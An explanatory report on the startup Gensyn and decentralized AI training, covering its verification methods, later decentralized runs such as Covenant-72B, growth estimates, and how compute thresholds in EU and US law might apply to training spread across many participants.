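# Gensyn, decentralized training and AI compute governance

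## What is Gensyn, and why would a network like it trouble compute governance?

Gensyn is a British startup, founded in 2020, that set out to build an open network on which anyone could train machine-learning models on other people's computers. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and computing power needed to train and run it. Most compute governance assumes that a powerful model is trained in a large data center with a known owner, but a network like the one Gensyn designed would have no owner. Gensyn never came close to training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and by late 2026 it had paused its training network and moved into prediction markets. But the design is public and the code for its main experiment is open source, so the problem for regulators does not depend on what the company does next.

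### Why regulators care about chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which can be copied anywhere once published. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and the buildings that house them are easy to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Demand that large is hard to hide from a grid operator. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep them from a particular buyer. They are quantifiable, because the compute used in training can be counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Finally, only a handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them.

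Four policy tools depend on these facts. A compute threshold applies a rule to a model or its developer once training has used more than a set amount of compute. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires cloud providers to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power. Export controls stop the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip that let someone verify or limit where the chip is or what it does. Each tool applies to an identifiable party, such as a developer, a cloud company, an exporter or the owner of a chip.

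Training does not have to happen in one building, but writers use the terms for the alternatives inconsistently. Kryś and colleagues propose to call training *distributed* when it runs across physically distant sites under one central coordinator, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They call it *decentralized* when a community supplies the hardware and no central entity coordinates the work. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters. The startup Prime Intellect trained it over the internet on GPUs (graphics chips that also do most of the arithmetic for AI) on different continents. Their example of traditional training, by one company at one site, is xAI's Grok 3.

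Distributed and decentralized training both rely on methods such as DiLoCo, in which machines work alone for many steps before exchanging updates, but they pose very different problems for a regulator. When OpenAI trains across several data centers, there is still one company responsible, with lawyers, an address and a chip order. A decentralized run might have thousands of contributors and nobody in charge, though Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025. Some server still synchronized the model, or some organization still assigned work to the machines. INTELLECT-1 is therefore a step toward decentralized training more than a pure case of it.

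### The company and its argument

Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded Gensyn. As a PhD student at Northumbria University in 2015, Fielding kept a machine full of GPUs under his desk. He told Wilser (2025), in *Ben Fielding*, that he had lots of proposals he could not run, while Google had thousands of GPUs for the same line of research. Grieve's background was in econometrics. The two met in early 2020 at the accelerator Entrepreneur First, according to *Meet Gensyn* (2023), a profile by Protocol Labs, one of the company's investors. They first worked with banks on federated learning, which trains models across data that stays with its owners, and concluded that processors were scarcer than data.

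In June 2023 the venture firm a16z led a $43 million funding round for Gensyn, bringing its total funding to more than $50 million. By then Gensyn planned to build a marketplace that would accept any type of hardware able to do the work, from data centers with spare capacity to laptops.

Gensyn made its case in *GPT@home*, an essay whose figures date it to 2024. The title alludes to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent idle computers to simulate proteins. During the pandemic, Folding@home reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, from two million devices. Gensyn argued that frontier training had become too expensive for all but a few companies, which left those companies in control of AI systems. It cited a prediction by Anthropic of $10 billion training runs from 2025. It added that nobody had networked together the world's many capable devices, such as gaming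 cards and Apple laptops.

Gensyn was fairly candid about the difficulties of decentralized training. When machines train copies of a one-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, each has to share 2 gigabytes of updates at every step. Over a one-gigabit connection, that takes at least 16 seconds, during which the chip may sit idle. One failed machine can stall all the others. Volunteers alone also don't supply enough computing power, because the cluster that trained GPT-4 had about three times the peak throughput of the volunteer computing project Folding@home.

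Gensyn proposed to address the shortage by paying people to supply computing power. Bitcoin consumes roughly 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year because the network pays its miners, and Gensyn put this at two orders of magnitude more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, would use. The comparison overstates the case for Gensyn's idea, because Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute hashes, and they never have to send each other gigabytes of model updates. But Bitcoin's electricity use does show that payment can draw in hardware on an enormous scale without anyone planning it. Gensyn acknowledged that not all computing power is interchangeable, and that methods for decentralized training then mostly topped out at one to two billion parameters, a few orders of magnitude short of GPT-4.

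People in AI policy have read the company's arguments. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball recommended a technical explanation by Jeff Amico, Gensyn's chief operating officer.

### How a job would run

The original design is in Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022). Gensyn has since marked the document out of date and replaced several parts, including the blockchain and the method of checking work, but the division of roles is still the easiest way in. A job goes through these steps:

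1. A customer, the Submitter, posts the model, its settings and a public location for the training data, which may be encrypted. Software estimates how many operations the job needs. The Submitter pays a fee based on that estimate and gets any excess back. A large job goes in as many separate tasks.
2. For each task the network picks one machine, the Solver, at random from those whose owners have put themselves forward. The Solver trains the model and saves intermediate states along the way.
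3. A Verifier re-runs portions of the training and measures how far the results lie from the Solver's.
4. A Whistleblower can check the Verifier. People who never find an error have little reason to keep looking, so the protocol plants errors now and then and pays a jackpot to whoever catches them.
5. If a Whistleblower raises a challenge, the blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) narrows the dispute to one basic operation and performs that operation itself. Honest parties collect their payment. Cheats can lose the deposit they put down to take part.

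Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, handle payments and disputes. Gensyn projected a price of about $0.40 an hour for the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip, compared with $2 at Amazon. The only performance test in the document is a simulation, run on a single Intel Core i7 processor, of training a small network to classify images.

Step 3 was the weak point. Checking that two results are close enough leaves a margin of error that a dishonest provider can try to exploit. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by people who worked at Gensyn, pointed out that researchers had already demonstrated practical attacks on this family of checks. Cryptographic proofs would remove the margin, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job being checked. Under Verde's scheme, the customer gives the same job to two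 or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with very little computing power works out who is wrong. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest, but a wrong answer goes through if all of them are dishonest.

The referee's method is a search. Suppose a run has 8,000 training steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Each sends the referee a hash of every checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the checkpoint changes. The referee finds the first fingerprint on which the two differ. Both providers then re-run only the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and after that they re-run the 20 steps that matter one by one. Three rounds are enough to find the exact step. With N checkpoints per round, the share of the job that each provider repeats is

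1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1),

which is a little over 5 percent for N = 20 and about 1 percent for N = 100. The saving has a price in storage, a few terabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at N = 100.

A referee with little computing power cannot rerun even one training step of a large model, so the search continues inside the step. A step is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, each passing its output to the next. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operator, and the referee finds the first operator where their records differ. Sometimes the records alone resolve the dispute, for instance if one provider built the wrong model. Otherwise the referee recomputes that single operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The checkpoint fingerprints combine these operator hashes, so a provider cannot change its records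 between the first search and the second.

This verification method fails if two honest machines get different answers, which they often do by default. Computers round after each addition, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different GPUs split long sums in different orders, so their results can differ in the last digits. Their fingerprints then won't match, and the referee has to handle a dispute even though nobody cheated.

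Gensyn addresses this with a software library called RepOps, which makes every machine add numbers in the same order but gives up some of the chip's ability to work in parallel. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model (one of Meta's open models) took 67 percent longer on an A100, a data-center chip, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. This extra time is in addition to the work of running every job at least twice.

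RepOps as Arun and colleagues described it worked only when each provider used a single GPU and 32-bit precision. They left multi-GPU training to future work. They also deferred building a referee that could run on a blockchain, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no native support for floating-point arithmetic. In early 2025, then, Gensyn had a convincing way to check small jobs but not large ones such as frontier training runs, which use thousands of GPUs at once.

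### What the design takes away from a regulator

Nobody approves the participants in Gensyn's network. A KYC rule depends on a cloud company that can ask a customer for a passport or company registration, and Gensyn wrote that its protocol needed "no administrative overseer or legal enforcement." The test network that opened in 2025 added what Fielding calls persistent identity, which makes a participant recognizable from one session to the next but doesn't have to include a legal name.

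Payments go through a token, the network's own digital currency, so an investigator has no cloud bill to request. However, Grieve expected most machine-learning customers to pay in ordinary money that would be converted to tokens behind the scenes, and a government can find a business that does the conversion.

Gensyn's checks apply to the work, not to the person requesting it. Verde checks whether a matrix multiplication is correct, regardless of who wants the model or what it is for. In *GPT@home*, Gensyn presented this neutrality as a virtue because users could train whatever models they preferred.

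Gensyn's 2022 design would, however, help governance in one respect. It records every task on a public ledger with an estimate of the operations involved, which is more than an outsider can learn about a job on a private cloud. Compute on such a network could still be quantified, at least task by task. It would be harder to link the tasks that make up one large job and to exclude anyone from the network.

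Gensyn's founders wanted it to be hard to keep people out of the network. They said so in an interview with the podcast Epicenter, recorded before the release of GPT-4 and transcribed by Sunny in *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*. Fielding's reason was mostly practical. He thought a central office that admitted new hardware suppliers would limit the network's growth. Grieve's was more political. He wanted access to computing power that no central entity could control or turn off, listed censorship resistance among the properties the network must have, and recalled that he and Fielding had bonded over free speech and Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance. He also objected to networks that rely on special secure chips, because dependence on particular manufacturers creates "a choke point of centralization" of the kind that hardware-enabled mechanisms need.

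Later statements were similar. "We believe in computational liberty," Grieve said in UKTN's *Gensyn raises £33.8m in a16z crypto-led round* (2023), and Fielding told Wilser in 2025 that people should have the right to build machine-learning technologies. In these remarks, they oppose the big cloud and AI companies and don't discuss compute thresholds or export rules.

### What ran on the network

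Gensyn opened its public test network in March 2025. Its main application was RL Swarm, which Fielding called "a somewhat hacky demo" and which was much narrower than the marketplace described in the *Litepaper*. Participants downloaded a small, already trained model, such as a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, and improved it by reinforcement learning. The model attempted puzzles, software scored the attempts, and training made the successful kind of answer more likely. RL Swarm did no pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

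Each node, meaning each participating machine, trained its own model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called SAPO. A node answers a question several times and shares the question, the correct solution and its own attempts as plain text. Other nodes choose from this shared pool, score what they pick, and use it to update their own models. Because nodes don't have to send model weights or gradients over the network, SAPO avoids the 16-second problem in *GPT@home*. However, a thousand nodes end up with a thousand small models rather than one large one.

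In the controlled test, eight Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion parameters each trained for 2,000 rounds on puzzles in areas such as arithmetic and logic. When each model learned half from its own attempts and half from the others', the group earned a total reward of 1,093, which was 94 percent more than the 562 earned without sharing. When three quarters of the material came from others, the total fell to 946 and performance swung up and down as models learned things and then forgot them. Some of the gain from sharing may have little to do with cooperation, because the sharing models could discard uninformative attempts before choosing from the pool, while the baseline models had to train on everything they produced.

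The open demonstration had thousands of nodes on varied hardware. After about 175 rounds, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in the swarm pulled ahead of identical models training alone. Qwen3, a newer and stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well alone as in the swarm. Amico and colleagues suspect that poor selection from the pool held it back. That is possible, but the result still weakens the case that the method will carry over to stronger models.

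Gensyn's publicity figures are much larger. In December 2025, the Gensyn Foundation's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar* (2025) reported more than two million models trained, 165,000 users and 90 million transactions. These self-reported figures average about twelve models per user, and a laptop that fine-tunes a small model for an hour could add one to the count. Nothing in them suggests that the machines ever worked together on a single large training run.

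### From training to prediction markets

The same announcement opened a sale of 3 percent of the supply of $AI, a token for payments, deposits and voting on the planned main network. The sale capped the network's valuation at $1 billion, the price of an a16z-led round two months earlier. On April 22, 2026, Gensyn (2026) launched its flagship product, Delphi, which is a prediction market rather than a training service. People create markets on future events and trade on the outcomes, and AI models decide who was right. Fielding had warned against this sort of move in the Epicenter interview, saying that expanding into other areas would confuse the product and that anyone who needed something besides machine-learning compute should go to a different protocol. By November 2026, Gensyn's home page gave the company's mission as building "machines that predict the future."

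Gensyn has stopped officially running its training network. Its *Overview* of the test network lists RL Swarm and all Gensyn-hosted nodes as paused, and two smaller training applications as discontinued. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* confirms that no official swarms are running and directs visitors to Delphi or to community-run swarms, which anyone with the code can start.

Gensyn still does some training. On its *News* page, the company presents open-1b as proof that a verifiable model is possible and says a successor, open-8b, is in training. If the names follow the usual convention, the models have one billion and eight billion parameters. Their selling point is that outsiders can audit the training, which continues the company's work on Verde. An audit can show that a computation followed its specified procedure equally well whether it ran in one company's data center or on many strangers'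 computers.

The pause also shows how centralized the network was in practice. Gensyn hosted nodes that it could switch off, and in the open demonstration it controlled the "judge" that scored everyone's models. A regulator with a question about RL Swarm in 2025 could have contacted Gensyn.

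## Could a decentralized network train a frontier-scale model?

Gensyn's machines never trained one large model together, but those in other networks have. The largest such run so far produced Covenant-72B, a model from early 2026 that is about as good as one Meta released in 2023. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla concluded that training over slow connections is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The runs since then suggest that even his growth figures were too high.

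### Getting around slow connections

Chips in a data center exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Sevilla's example is a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose every node trains a full copy and exchanges updates after each step, as in Gensyn's one-billion-parameter example. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one update takes

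2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

The main remedy is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. All nodes start from the same copy of the model. After many steps alone, each works out how far its parameters have moved, and the network applies the average movement to the shared copy. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵣ is what node r has at the end, the simplest version of the update is

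new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ),

where α controls how far the shared model moves. With α = 1, the new model is just the average of the nodes' models.

Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470, which would take about 11 years. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 16 months. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that 500 local steps and 4-bit updates work together on a model this large. Each node would also still need enough memory for the whole model.

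A saving of this size is realistic, though. The example cuts communication by a factor of 4,000 (500 × 8), and Covenant-72B achieved slightly more by a different route, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. Its nodes exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which shrank an update by a factor of

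(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Over 30 steps, the saving is about 4,400. Each node also stored the changes it hadn't sent and added them to its next update, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent.

Covenant-72B's nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82 percent. Lidin and colleagues report the Covenant-72B results for connections of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. But even after compression, an update to 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, about twice the reported communication time. The real connections were therefore probably much faster.

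Sevilla also estimated how much further these techniques could go. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo, with 100 local steps, and 8-bit updates. Smaller and sparser updates could allow a model eight times larger on the same connections. A model that size also needs about eight times the data, so training it would take about 64 times the compute. Exchanging parts of the model while the rest keeps training could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, close to the scale of GPT-4.

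### Splitting the model between nodes

DiLoCo requires each node to hold the entire model, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to use gaming cards and laptops. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-center chips. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour. Cruz works on a competing system at Macrocosmos, but he has a point that "permissionless" means little to people who can't afford the equipment.

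The alternative is to give each node only a few of the model's layers. Data passes through the nodes in order, and the corrections travel back the other way. The nodes have to communicate on every batch of data, but they spend a smaller share of their time waiting on slow connections as models grow. This is because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between nodes but quadruples the computing each node does. Compression can also shrink the data sent between layers by a factor of up to 100.

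The startup Pluralis Research used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, trained it over 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63 percent as much text as a centralized group of H100s with the same total computing power would have. No participant ever held the full model, but Pluralis kept some control because it ran the service that admitted new nodes and assigned their layers.

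Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across a network than pretraining, because much of the work is attempting problems, which each node can do without waiting for the others. A node downloads a recent copy of the model, generates answers and sends them back as text. A smaller group of machines uses the scored answers to update the model. The copies can be two to five updates out of date, so nodes can keep generating answers while new versions download. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained. These nodes all contributed to a single model, unlike those in Gensyn's RL Swarm. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

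### The cost in quality

A DiLoCo run learns less from the same amount of computing as the number of nodes increases. Sevilla cites experiments in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then the penalty at 10,000 nodes is

1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) = 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6.

The network would need about six times as much compute as a data center to produce an equally good model. This is a naive extrapolation from eight nodes to 10,000, and the real figure could be much lower or higher.

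The penalty in this calculation depends on the number of nodes, not the number of chips, so 50 nodes would have a penalty of only about two even if each had thousands of chips. The methods therefore suit a few large sites much better than thousands of homes. Results at small scale are also encouraging. INTELLECT-1 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as a version of Qwen2.5-Coder from the same period that took a similar amount of compute.

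A company with several data centers of its own has a much easier task. Microsoft and Google are building gigawatt-scale sites with fast links between them. They would struggle to find 10 gigawatts of power in one place, but could divide a run that needs that much into ten parts. Sevilla expects such companies to leave training over the public internet to smaller groups, because the companies can afford something more efficient.

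### Gathering enough chips

At the end of 2025, Sevilla put the largest decentralized pretraining runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. However, decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training was growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the time to close it would be

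ln(gap) ÷ ln(20/5).

If decentralized training could keep growing as fast as it has, it would close a 1,000-fold gap with frontier training in five years. Sevilla estimates five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. On either estimate, decentralized training would catch up around 2031.

The world has enough chips. Sevilla counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and each of the largest data centers had less than 2 percent of them. By May 2026 the total was around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Many of these chips may sit idle for long periods, but a decentralized project could persuade only some of their owners to take part. To estimate how many, Sevilla looked at what earlier networks had attracted.

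Folding@home, which Gensyn had also cited, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak rate, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. This assumes that volunteers would sustain that rate for more than three months, and that all their hardware would be as useful for training as for simulating proteins. It also leaves out the quality penalty. Extending the naive rule to Folding@home's two million devices gives a penalty of a factor of about 17, which would leave the equivalent of little more than 10^24 FLOP.

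The other was Bitcoin, whose equipment Sevilla valued at $30 billion by multiplying the network's total capacity by one mining company's cost per unit of capacity. The same money would pay for about a gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining chips can't train models, so this is an estimate of how much investment a network could attract. Bitcoin also pays miners in a currency that people already want, an advantage that a training network may never have because it has to produce a model worth paying for.

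Sevilla concluded that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current compute, and that growth of 20 times a year could therefore last three to six years. But at that rate, 50-fold growth takes only 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8 years. The estimate of three to six years is right only if the limit rises fivefold each year along with the frontier. If it doesn't, the networks will run out of new hardware well before they catch up.

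### What happened in 2026

The table compares the main runs. It uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Who supplied the hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
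| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone with eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | One company, renting chips | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Anyone its admission service accepted | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these because it combined scale with open participation. The company Covenant AI organized it on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. At least 70 people or groups participated during the run, with a limit of 20 in any one round. To keep out cheats, a validator tested whether a participant's update improved the model, and whether it helped more on their assigned data than on other data. This check is looser than Gensyn's Verde, but it works when honest participants' machines get slightly different answers.

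Covenant-72B performed similarly to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2, but did worse on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). The scores show that a permissionless network can train a competent 72-billion-parameter model. They can't show exactly how much the slow connections hurt performance because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the two models' data and training recipes differed.

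Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had sixteen months earlier, which is slightly under fivefold growth a year, not 20-fold. Frontier training compute has been growing at about the same rate, so on these two runs the gap isn't closing. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but Consilience 40B doesn't support faster growth either. Lidin and colleagues list it at 1.2 trillion tokens, while the top of Sevilla's range, presumably the same run, would imply about 2.5 trillion. If Sevilla's figure is right, Covenant-72B used less compute than a run from the year before.

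Consilience also performed poorly for its size. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treated the run as proof that the network could handle a large model, and announced a move "from provability to performance" with a series of smaller experiments.

Orion-100B had more parameters than any of the others, but Macrocosmos trained it for only about two days before stopping to save money. Training ran on 48 A100 chips in five American data centers, at about 65 percent of the speed of the same chips in one place. That is a good result for such a large model split into 16 parts. At its average of 9,000 tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B. One company rented all the chips, so this was also distributed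 training. Cruz lists open participation as a later stage of the project.

Bittensor might have produced a larger model. Covenant AI left the network on April 10, 2026, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) then reported that Subnet 3, the part of the network Covenant AI had used, planned a trillion-parameter run for May under the new name Teutonic. The model that Subnet 3 published in August had 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the planned number.

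This model, Teutonic-I, came out of a contest. Each participant downloaded the current best version, trained it separately, and submitted the result. A submission that was measurably better at predicting text became the new version to beat. In 70 days, 203 of 2,163 such challenges succeeded. The model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports 75.3 percent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, but does not analyze whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

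The contest avoids the bandwidth problem because participants never have to synchronize during training. But it limits the model to what one participant can train alone, and it discards the work behind every failed challenge. Participants chose their own hardware and data, and nobody has published a total for the compute they used. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralized run with a known compute total.

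### The frontier may be closer than it looked

All these comparisons depend on estimates of how much compute the leading companies use, and the estimates for Anthropic were too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as Claude Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

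Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, so its gap to many leading models is much smaller than its 1,000-fold gap to Grok 4. But a network of 10,000 nodes subject to the sixfold penalty would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP to match a centralized run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than 1,000 times what Covenant-72B used. Anthropic also gets more out of each operation through methods it doesn't fully publish. A decentralized group with the same compute but without those methods would train a weaker model.

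Reinforcement learning could help the decentralized groups more. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If much of the improvement in AI comes from reinforcement learning, a network could start from a strong open model, as INTELLECT-2 did, and do only this stage, which is the easiest to distribute. It would still depend on a company to pretrain and release that model.

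In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier models take tens or hundreds of thousands. He called it "a long way from the frontier" but thought the technology was worth tracking. He could imagine phones and other devices running many models from distributed training, while the cloud mostly ran proprietary ones. Pluralis-8B and Teutonic-I, both under nine billion parameters, are already small enough to run on a good laptop.

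## Can compute thresholds and cloud customer checks reach training spread over many sites?

A compute threshold applies to a training run however many sites it uses, because it is based on the total operations used to train the model, wherever the chips are. If ten data centers each contribute 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But spreading out a run changes who can notice it and can leave nobody clearly responsible for complying. Cloud customer checks are easier to get around, since each provider sees only the work on its own machines.

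### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. California's frontier model law, SB 53, starts at 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" under that law and have additional duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier model laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

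The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It was mainly meant to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to tell the government about their plans, and Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, thought a threshold was fine for that purpose. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At least one current federal proposal has used the same number. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Lori Trahan, the sponsor, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but gives no compute trigger for any of the three. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also gave no figure when it announced the SAFE AI Act's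 outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would, however, let a federal testing body require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models," and compute is the most obvious input.

The law firm Cravath (2026) explains that regulators use FLOP because they treat the number of calculations as a rough measure of a model's capability. A developer can also estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

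### Who has to comply

A company that trains a model across several data centers knows how much compute it used in total. An open network's training compute can be easier for outsiders to measure than a company's. Covenant-72B's organizers published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so anyone can calculate that training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Leading companies rarely publish the equivalent figures. It may be harder, however, to identify the developer of a network's model.

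SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. According to the text on CounselStack, this person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the law's definition. Gensyn's original design would fit that wording fairly well, because the customer who posts a job and pays for all of it has initiated the training, while the people who do pieces of it have each used too little computing power to count. If the Covenant-72B run had been about 200 times larger, it would also have had an obvious developer under the law, the company Covenant AI.

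The contest that produced Teutonic-I is a harder case. Each winner trained the previous winner's model further. If 200 people took a model past 10^26 operations this way, no one person would have used that much compute. The organizer may have initiated the training, but a court would have to decide whether it "used" computing power that belonged to the contestants. California is still working out the details of its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the open questions.

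The EU's AI Act instead puts the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, which Article 3 defines as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even for free. Owning the chips doesn't make anyone a provider. For a model like Covenant-72B, the provider would again be the company that organized and released it. If anonymous contributors trained a model and one of them uploaded it under a pseudonym, the uploader would best fit the definition, but regulators might never learn who that was. They could more easily find a company that sold a product built on the model, but the duties for the model itself would still fall on its provider. No decentralized run has come close to 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has had to decide who the provider is for a model above that threshold.

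A network with little money would also have lighter duties in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws apply a revenue test only to "large" developers, so a network with no revenue could still fall under the basic rules. Similarly, the heavier duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A smaller developer would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. The Commerce Department could also order it to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, although an organizer might be unable to stop participants who already had the model and the code.

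Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would set a revenue threshold of $50 million even for its basic tier. A network without revenue would not be covered, whatever it trained. A revenue test makes sense as protection for startups, but it is based on the assumption that anyone who can train a frontier model must be a rich company.

Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because a network can start from a model that someone else has trained. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and any substantial modification. Suppose a company releases a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a network adds 2 × 10^25 through reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, though neither party used enough compute alone to reach the threshold. The network is presumably the developer, since it pushed the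 total over the threshold, but it supplied less than a fifth of the compute.

### How soon a network could cross a threshold

Starting from Covenant-72B, the time to reach a threshold is

years = ln(threshold ÷ 4.8 × 10^23) ÷ ln(growth per year).

| Growth in compute per year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

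Starting from Covenant-72B in early 2026, a network growing at the faster rate would cross the EU threshold in early 2027 and the American one by the end of that year. The slower rate is more realistic because it is close to the actual growth between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. At that rate, the network would cross them around the start of 2028 and in the middle of 2029, though even that pace requires someone to keep organizing larger runs.

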